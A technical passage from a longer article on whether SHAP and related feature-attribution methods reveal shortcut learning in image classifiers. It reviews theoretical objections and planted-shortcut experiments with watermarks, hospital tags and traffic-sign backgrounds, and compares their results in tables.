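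The tables have the same weakness as removing one feature at a time. If either the object or the tag is enough to produce the prediction, editing only one of them never changes it, so both get a count of zero. Pixel-group SHAP would give each a positive attribution.

Edits can also show which property of a region the classifier relies on, which SHAP values cannot. In a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with a different background colour for each digit, Hinns and Martens changed each background to the next digit's colour, which changed the prediction every time. SHAP values could have shown that the background mattered, but not that its colour was the reason.

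### What the theoretical objections cover

Several papers argue that Shapley values are unsuitable for explaining models. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues object to both conditional and marginal removal, for the reasons already given (*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, 2020).

Duplicating a feature can change the other features' SHAP values. Suppose region A adds 2 alone, region B adds 4 alone, and together they add 4. A gets a SHAP value of 1 and B gets 3. Now add region C, which contains the same information as B. A falls to 0.67, while B and C get 1.67 each. The information in B and C now gets 3.33 in total instead of 3, although the classifier's behaviour is effectively the same.

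Kumar and colleagues prove this for conditional removal. The same arithmetic applies to a fixed fill if the classifier treats B and C as interchangeable. As with the hospital token, the values depend on the grouping but are correct for the chosen game.

Under the logical definition used in two papers from 2023, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one rule that explains the prediction and has no unnecessary conditions. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one in functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, however many inputs there are. These results prove that such functions exist, but don't show how often image classifiers behave like them.

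The most general objection comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers any method whose attributions sum to the change in the model's output and, for a model that simply adds up separate effects, give each feature the value it would get alone. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. The user wants to know how the model behaves when a feature changes by a small amount, and tries to work this out from the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

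$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

For the worst-case model, sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding it absent. No test based on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than a coin flip, which gives 0.5 for both.

A watermark can have the same SHAP attribution in two classifiers that respond differently to a small change in its brightness. Suppose the watermark is the only feature, its brightness is 0.6, and the fill is black. The first classifier's score rises from 0 to 2 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. The second classifier's score stays at 0 until the brightness reaches 0.5, then rises to 2 at 0.6 and keeps rising. The watermark's attribution is 2 in both cases, but making the watermark slightly brighter changes only the second score.

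The theorem requires a set of models flexible enough to include such functions, a condition neural networks easily meet. The reference images must also include values outside the small range of interest. A version for groups of features lets several features change at once. Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional SHAP to future work.

A shortcut check usually tests whether the score changes when the fill replaces the watermark, rather than when the watermark becomes slightly fainter. In the one-feature example, both scores drop by exactly 2, matching the attribution. With several groups, the drop may not match the attribution, as the game with the object and the tag showed. The theorem therefore rules out using SHAP to predict the effect of a slightly fainter watermark, but SHAP may still be useful for choosing which regions to test.

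Bilodeau and colleagues also compared attributions with the effects of direct changes to images in three standard datasets. Their SHAP explainer hid groups of pixels, but they scored it on single pixels. They changed a pixel's value by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution indicated how much the output varied. SHAP, LIME and the gradient-based methods all performed close to random guessing. Hiding a whole token is a much larger change, so SHAP could do better there.

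Their alternative is to query the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 queries can detect at least 90% of cases where changing ten watermark pixels by 5% changes the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes that the output never changes too steeply. Removing or pasting the token also tests the model directly and takes far fewer queries, but it covers only a few specific changes.

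### A statistical reading of the Shapley value

Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, link Shapley values to hypothesis tests. For feature $j$ and a coalition $C$ of visible features, the null hypothesis is that revealing $j$ doesn't change the distribution of the model's output:

$$H_0:\; f(\tilde X_{C \cup \{j\}}) \overset{d}{=} f(\tilde X_C).$$

Here $\tilde X_C$ is the input with the features in $C$ visible and the rest drawn at random from values that are plausible given those in $C$. The test scores one such input with $j$ visible and $K$ inputs with $j$ also drawn at random. If $m$ of the $K$ scores are at least as high as the first score, the p-value is $(1+m)/(K+1)$.

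Each coalition has its own test. Teneggi and colleagues combine them into a test of whether feature $j$ matters in at least one coalition. If the output lies between 0 and 1, the expected p-value $p_j$ satisfies

$$p_j \le 2\left(1 - \frac{K}{K+1}\,\phi_j\right).$$

For large $K$, a Shapley value of 0.975 guarantees an expected p-value of at most 0.05. A value of 0.5 guarantees only that the expected p-value is at most 1, which is always true. The bound is therefore useful only when a single feature accounts for almost the whole output.

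In the blood-smear experiment, when one quadrant contained an infected cell, its Shapley value was about 1 and all its p-values were near zero. When two quadrants each contained one, both Shapley values were about 0.5, so the bound could no longer show that either quadrant mattered, although both clearly did. For one of these quadrants, however, the individual tests rejected the null hypothesis in every coalition that left out the other infected quadrant.

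A small p-value doesn't prove that the classifier uses a feature, because with conditional sampling, a watermark can change the distribution of scores even if the classifier ignores it. In the blood-smear experiment, Teneggi and colleagues used an average over the training set as the fill instead of conditional samples. The test also applies to one image at a time and detects only increases in the output, so it can't replace the hospital plan's comparisons across 200 radiographs.

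### Combining the attribution with the intervention

The plan should define "high" and "large" in advance. For the hospital token, attribution could count as high if its median is at least +0.5 and exceeds the control patch's. An intervention effect could count as large if it produces a median logit change of at least 0.5 in the predicted direction, after subtracting the change caused by the control edit.

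| | Large intervention effect | Small intervention effect |
|---|---|---|
| **High attribution** | The results support the hypothesis. Measure accuracy on images without the correlation, then retrain to see whether the correlation is the cause. | Other regions may duplicate the feature, or the fill may have produced the attribution. Remove the suspected duplicates together, and repeat SHAP with another fill. |
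| **Low attribution** | Effects may cancel, duplicates may share the credit, or the fill may resemble the feature. If the control edits rule out an artefact, treat the reliance as real and recompute SHAP with other groups. | If removing and pasting the feature both have little effect, the results refute the hypothesis for this feature, class and kind of image. Test any broader suspicion with a balanced test set. |

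When the SHAP attribution and an intervention disagree, the intervention should usually count for more because it directly tests the change that the hypothesis is about. But an intervention can miss a shortcut if other cues in the image have the same effect. In the hospital example with ten redundant groups, the token's attribution is only +0.3. Removing the token from hospital A's radiographs, or pasting it into others from A, doesn't change the logit because the other nine cues are already there. Pasting it into radiographs from hospital B, which contain none of the cues, adds 3 to the logit. An analyst who tested only A's radiographs would wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the token.

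## How the check performs when the truth is known

Researchers can test the check by adding a shortcut to the training data and seeing whether the attributions reveal it. They also need a comparison classifier trained without the shortcut, and to test pixel-group SHAP they must compute the attributions by hiding groups of pixels. Of the experiments below, only the one with traffic signs meets all these conditions.

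### Traffic signs in typical surroundings

Sielemann and colleagues generated six datasets of German traffic signs with 82 classes each. Signs appeared in their most probable surroundings in three datasets and in random surroundings in the other three. Each group of three had one dataset with a fixed camera angle, one with moderate variation and one with high variation. Rendering software produced every image, so the datasets differed only in surroundings and camera angle.

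They trained three networks on each dataset: ResNet-50 and two sizes of a newer design, ConvNeXt. They then ran KernelSHAP on 16,400 test images with typical surroundings and a fixed camera angle. The pixel groups were 49 cells of 32 by 32 pixels, with 1,000 sampled coalitions per image and a fill of zero. The object share was the positive attribution inside the sign divided by all positive attribution. (The paper also describes the denominator as the total absolute attribution, which would give lower shares.)

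The last column of the table estimates how much each network relied on the surroundings. It is the accuracy gap between test images with typical and random surroundings for the network trained on typical surroundings, minus the same gap for its counterpart trained on random ones. For ConvNeXt-Small with a fixed camera, the estimate is 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04 percentage points.

| Network, camera angle | Object share, random surroundings in training | Object share, typical surroundings in training | Drop in share (points) | Extra accuracy gap (points) |
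|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small, fixed | 65.89% | 63.33% | 2.6 | 0.04 |
| ConvNeXt-Small, moderate | 65.36% | 63.26% | 2.1 | 0.04 |
| ConvNeXt-Small, high | 64.37% | 63.87% | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, fixed | 63.65% | 61.91% | 1.7 | 0.06 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, moderate | 63.64% | 62.47% | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, high | 64.26% | 62.88% | 1.4 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50, fixed | 74.18% | 73.12% | 1.1 | 0.05 |
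| ResNet-50, moderate | 73.62% | 73.03% | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50, high | 73.74% | 74.05% | −0.3 | 0.05 |

Training on typical surroundings lowered KernelSHAP's object share in eight of nine comparisons, by 0.49 to 2.57 points. So the share usually moved in the right direction, but by very little.

A small drop may be correct, because the shortcut was weak. The surroundings only indicate whether a sign belongs in town, in the countryside or in both, which leaves dozens of possible classes. Every network scored between 99.15% and 99.89% on both kinds of test image. An extra gap of 0.04 percentage points is about 20 images out of 49,200. The experiment therefore can't show how KernelSHAP would perform on a classifier that relied heavily on the background.

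The drop in object share was also a poor guide to how much the surroundings mattered. ConvNeXt-Small with a fixed camera had the largest drop in share and one of the smallest accuracy gaps. This is only weak evidence against KernelSHAP, since the gaps depend on a few dozen images and the shares come only from images with a fixed camera.

Sielemann and colleagues report a permutation test with p = 0.0001 for the claim that training on typical surroundings improves accuracy in typical surroundings. The test used 54 pairs of results, but fewer than 54 were independent because they include two saved versions of each network from the same training run.

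Each object share appears to come from a single trained network. The 95% intervals extend at most 0.35 points on either side, but they reflect only the variation between images. Retraining from a different random start might change a share by more than that. Having nine comparisons partly makes up for this. If the surroundings made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, at least eight of the nine would show a drop only about 2% of the time. This makes the direction of the effect fairly credible, but not the size of any single drop.

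### What else changes the object share

The choice of architecture affected the object share much more than the shortcut did. ResNet-50's share was 8 to 10 percentage points higher than ConvNeXt-Small's on the same training data. A rule that accepts any classifier with a share above 70% would have passed all six ResNet-50 networks and failed all twelve ConvNeXt networks, whatever backgrounds they had trained on.

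The task also had a larger effect than typical surroundings. Networks trained on signs of a single shape had higher object shares in all nine comparisons, by 2.72 to 8.01 points. The average increase was 4.8 points, about four times the average drop with typical surroundings. But these networks were also trained on 12,500 images instead of 41,000, so the need to recognise outlines may not explain the whole increase.

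The object share also varied with the shape of the sign. For ConvNeXt-Small, it was 72% to 74% for rectangular signs, 65% to 67% for circular ones and 58% to 62% for triangular ones. A likely reason is that the shapes differ in area. A circle covers 79% of a square of the same width, and an equilateral triangle covers 43%.

Sielemann and colleagues repeated this comparison with grids of 14 by 14 and 28 by 28 cells. The shares fell, but rectangular signs still had the highest and triangular signs the lowest. The coarse cells are therefore unlikely to have caused the ranking, though area still could have. The finest grid has 784 cells, so if they kept 1,000 coalitions, the regression had barely more scores than unknowns, and sampling error alone would lower the share.

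Differences in area cannot explain the drops in the table, because each row compares two networks on the same test images. An auditor with only one network cannot make this comparison, and can infer nothing about how that network was trained from a share of 63% alone.

An analyst couldn't see the difference in a few heatmaps either. The published intervals imply that the share varied between images with a standard deviation of about 22 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 2.6 points at the 5% significance level, the analyst would need about 1,150 images for each network, or fewer if both networks were given the same images and compared image by image.

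The same experiment shows that results for one attribution method don't necessarily carry over to another. For ConvNeXt-Small with a fixed camera, KernelSHAP's object share fell by 2.6 points when the surroundings became informative, while Grad-CAM's rose by 4.1 points.

### Watermarks and visual salience

A region can also get a high attribution because it is visually salient (bright or sharp-edged), whether or not the classifier has learned a shortcut. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation with a much stronger shortcut than the traffic-sign surroundings.

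The experiment used small convolutional networks trained to tell cats from dogs in 9,600 photographs, with three versions of the training data. In the class-linked version, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each. The third version had no watermarks. Each version was used to train 25 networks, using five random splits of the data and five random starts.

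The explanation methods were GradientSHAP, integrated gradients, two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation and deconvolution, another method that works backwards through the network. All of them give values to single pixels. Clark and colleagues took absolute values and divided the average attribution per pixel in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image:

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{D_w}\sum_{i \in W} |a_i|}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i} |a_i|}.$$

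Here $W$ is the watermark's area, $D_w$ is its number of pixels, $D$ is the number of pixels in the image, and $|a_i|$ is a pixel's absolute attribution averaged over its colour channels. The watermark covered 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12.1%, so an RIW of 2 means the watermark got 24.2% of the absolute attribution.

The table converts the average RIW for GradientSHAP into absolute shares. The other columns give the AUC for telling dogs from cats.

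| Watermarks in training | AUC, class-linked test images | AUC, balanced test images | AUC, no watermarks | Watermark area's share, watermark present | Same area's share, no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 | 22% | 13% |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 | 20% | 13% |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 | 28% | 14% |

The network trained on class-linked watermarks clearly relied on them, because its AUC fell from 0.923 to 0.790 when they no longer indicated the class. Yet the watermark received only slightly more attribution in its heatmaps than in those of the network trained on balanced data, and less than in those of the network trained without watermarks. Someone looking at a heatmap from any of the three could easily suspect that network of relying on the watermark.

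Clark and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in RIW each factor explained. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67%, depending on the method, but whether the training watermarks were class-linked or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the classifier, also gave the watermark extra weight, and the presence of the watermark explained 39% of the variation in the filter's values.

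The 2% to 3% figure understates how well the methods separate the two kinds of training, because half of the test images had no watermark for the network to react to. Calculating from the published means and standard errors for watermarked images alone gives roughly 10% to 20%. That is still low, but an average over hundreds of images would show the difference.

### Did the networks really ignore the watermark?

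A high attribution would be a false alarm only if the watermark had no effect on the classifier. The network trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.898 on clean images but 0.847 on images with class-linked watermarks, so the watermark probably did affect its output. The drop was larger when most of the watermarks were on dogs than when they were balanced between the classes, which suggests that the watermark shifted this network's output toward "cat". GradientSHAP gives zero attribution to any pixel that never affects the output. Some of the watermark's attribution may therefore correctly reflect the effect of an unfamiliar mark on the network, even though the network never learned to use it as a shortcut.

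This reply works less well for the network trained on balanced watermarks. Its AUC stayed between 0.886 and 0.892 on all three kinds of test image, but the watermark still got 20% of the absolute attribution. This may be because of suppression, where the network uses the watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark's effect from the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues warn that an attribution method can't distinguish suppression from a shortcut.

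Discarding the signs makes the problem worse. If one watermark pixel adds 0.5 to the "dog" logit and another subtracts 0.5, their net effect is zero, but their absolute attributions add up to 1. If both pixels belong to one group and their effects don't depend on anything else, pixel-group SHAP gives that group an attribution of zero.

The experiment on colour encoding suggests that the reference image also affects the attributions. Clark and colleagues trained new networks on the same photographs with the pixel values reversed, so that 0 meant white instead of black. GradientSHAP then gave the watermark's area less relative attribution when the watermark was present than when it was absent. They see this as evidence that GradientSHAP is highly sensitive to raw pixel values.

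For example, suppose a classifier's score rises by 1 for each unit of brightness in either of two patches, a watermark of brightness 0.9 and fur of brightness 0.3.

| Reference or fill | Watermark's attribution | Fur's attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| White | −0.1 | −0.7 |

The classifier weighs the watermark and the fur equally, but a black reference makes the watermark seem three times as important as the fur, and a white one makes the fur seem seven times as important as the watermark. Reversing the encoding changes a reference of zero from black to white. For a linear classifier like this one, KernelSHAP gives the same values as GradientSHAP, which is another reason to repeat the test with a dark and a light fill.

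The network that had never seen a watermark would be a misleading comparison classifier. The watermark's share was 28% for that network and 22% for the suspect network, so the suspect would appear to rely on the watermark less than the reference does. The comparison classifier should instead be trained on images that contain the feature equally often in every class, much as the hospital plan requires equal pneumonia rates.

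Pixel-group SHAP could run on the same networks with little computation. Every photograph exists with and without the watermark, so the clean version of those pixels can serve as the watermark's fill, which isolates the watermark from the picture beneath it. With four groups, 1,440 test images and 75 networks, exact values would take about 1.7 million queries. The watermark's signed value for "dog" should be clearly positive after class-linked training and near zero after balanced training. Clark and colleagues did not run this test, so their results don't show whether pixel-group SHAP would distinguish the two kinds of training.

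Another test used image brightness as a shortcut, which no region can isolate. Half of the animal photographs were darkened and half of the vehicle photographs were lightened. A network trained on the resulting set had an AUC of 0.968 on similar images but 0.643 when brightness no longer indicated the class. Four of the five methods, including GradientSHAP, gave the lightness channel more attribution in brighter images, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, behaved differently.

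### Hospital tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Concern about false alarms predates the watermark experiment. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues planted three shortcuts in hand radiographs, knee radiographs and dog photographs: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They used the spurious score to confirm which networks relied on the planted feature. The attribution methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, none of which hides groups of pixels.

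They compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for integrated gradients with the tag. In the first two rows, the ideal map highlights only the tag.

| Heatmaps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag, and the ideal map | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
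| Sound network, and the ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Both networks, images with the tag | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Both networks, images without the tag | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

A reliable method would have high numbers in the top row and low ones below it. The heatmaps highlighted the tag for networks that relied on it, but on dogs they highlighted it almost as much for a sound network (0.77) as for one that relied on it (0.79). Guided backpropagation had the best top-row score on all three datasets but was more prone to false alarms. Every method did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

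The bottom row represents an analyst who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal the shortcut in this situation. But a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 is hard to interpret. Maps from two sound networks trained from different random starts might be no more alike, so the analyst wouldn't know what a difference between the maps meant.

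### Can people find the shortcut?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model. Only one of the two groups knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious feature.

Some participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. Still others saw the training images that most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The table gives median ratings.

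| What people saw | Sound classifier, not warned | Sound classifier, warned | Flawed classifier, not warned | Flawed classifier, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group clearly rejected the flawed classifier without a warning, and only the group that saw TCAV results did so with one. The heatmaps were of some use, since people who saw SmoothGrad's gave the flawed classifier a median rating one point lower than the sound one. But that rating was 3, which is neutral on this scale, and somebody deciding whether to deploy a classifier needs a clearer result.

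The study is evidence against giving people heatmaps and asking for their overall impression. It is weaker evidence about a written test plan, in which the analyst measures the attribution of a specified region and compares it with a control. It also doesn't show how well people would do with signed values for a few labelled pixel groups.

### A reply to the pessimistic results

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that similarity scores are a bad way to judge explanations. They built artificial heatmaps for the task of telling hearts from ovals, with a stripe as the shortcut. On the test for a known shortcut, ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and random ones scored 0.965, so the measure barely separated a perfect method from a useless one.

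This conflicts with Adebayo and colleagues, who found similarities below 0.005 for random images. The scale of the heatmaps may explain the difference. For two images with the same mean, variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, the similarity is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + c}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c}.$$

For pixel values between 0 and 1, the constant $c$ is usually 0.0009. If two unrelated heatmaps each have a variance of 0.04, their similarity is 0.01. If each has a variance of 0.00001, the similarity is 0.98, because $c$ is much larger than the variances. Two faint maps can therefore score as almost identical while highlighting different places, which is a problem with the score rather than with the attributions.

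The alternative is to train another classifier to predict from a heatmap whether the network that produced it relies on the shortcut. The explainer divergence score is that classifier's accuracy on heatmaps from new networks, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For each planted feature, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They used 70 of each to train the heatmap classifier and the other 30 of each to test it.

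| Planted feature | All images | Images without the feature, from the class it goes with | Images without the feature, from other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.799 | 0.837 | 0.590 |
| Stripe | 0.831 | 0.901 | 0.689 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.717 | 0.857 | 0.610 |

The heatmaps therefore contained information about the shortcut, even for images that didn't show it. Random heatmaps scored about 0.51 in the earlier artificial test, as expected. Cardozo and colleagues add that people often can't see this information, which fits the poor results of the study with 200 participants.

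The reply is only partly convincing. The heatmap classifier learned from 140 networks that its makers had already labelled sound or flawed, and the flawed ones all used the same planted feature. An auditor who suspects nothing doesn't have such a collection. The result shows that the heatmaps contain the information, but not that anyone could use it to find an unknown shortcut.

It may not carry over to pixel-group SHAP either. A network that relies on a stripe may react to the empty place where the stripe would be. If the fill looks like that empty background, hiding the place changes nothing, so its SHAP value is zero.

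Later work had more success by combining maps from many images. Segment Attribution Tables and OSCAR both detected planted shortcuts, but they used gradient-based methods and had help that an auditor may lack, such as a named watermark or a reference network trained on balanced data.

### Measuring what the shortcut replaces

A shortcut can also affect how the classifier uses the rest of the image, because a classifier that relies on the shortcut can rely less on the real features. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) used this idea to compare explanation methods, though not SHAP. They tested TCAV, three versions of a method that trains a simpler model to imitate the classifier, and their own method, Hide and Seek.

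Hide and Seek uses a model trained on images and text to find photographs of a concept, such as "smiling", and to locate it in each one. It then hides that region and measures how far the class probability falls. This is similar to the step of a SHAP calculation in which everything else is visible, so the method can miss a feature that duplicates another.

Tokas and colleagues added a coloured block to images in a fixed position, with a different colour for each class. They trained a separate classifier for each proportion of images with the block, from 0% to 100%. For each classifier, they averaged the absolute attributions of real concepts. They used 26 concepts for a dataset of faces and 103 for one of everyday scenes. They did not measure the attribution of the block itself.

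If a method works, these attributions should fall as the classifier becomes less accurate on images without the block. For Hide and Seek, the correlation between attribution and accuracy was 0.85 on faces and 0.82 on scenes. For TCAV, it was 0.27 and −0.42, and neither was statistically significant. Each version of the imitation method had a negative correlation on at least one dataset.

The paper describes this correlation inconsistently. The text refers to accuracy on clean images and four proportions of images with the block, while the caption refers to an accuracy gap and eleven proportions. The correlation should be positive under either description, so the expected direction is clear, but the exact calculation is uncertain.

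Part of the result may also be automatic, because a classifier that relies entirely on the block may give nearly the same output for every clean image, whether or not a smile or a hat is hidden. The low attributions would then be correct, but they wouldn't show what had replaced the real features. A classifier that has learned nothing would produce the same pattern. Weak attributions across the whole object are therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but the block still needs its own pixel group.

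### The tests side by side

"Known" in the table means that the researchers measured the planted feature's region directly, or that participants had a warning.

| Test | Method | Shortcut | Known? | Signs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sielemann and colleagues | KernelSHAP on 49 cells | Typical surroundings of traffic signs | Yes | Positive values only | Object share fell in 8 of 9 comparisons, by at most 2.57 points |
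| Clark and colleagues | GradientSHAP and four other pixel-level methods | Watermark | Yes | Discarded | High attribution whether or not the watermark was class-linked |
| Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps | Four gradient-based methods | Tag or stripes | Both | Unclear | Found when known, with many false alarms; not found when unknown |
| Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps | Four gradient-based methods | Blurred background | Both | Unclear | Not reliably found, even when known |
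| Adebayo and colleagues, 200 people | SmoothGrad | Planted feature in dog photographs | Both | Unclear | Median rating of 3 out of 5 for the flawed classifier, with or without a warning |
| Cardozo and colleagues | Heatmaps judged by a trained classifier | Square, stripe or noise | Yes, through the training networks | Unclear | 72% to 83% of heatmaps sorted correctly |
| Tokas and colleagues | Hide and Seek | Coloured block | No, only real concepts measured | Discarded | Attribution of real concepts fell as reliance on the block grew |
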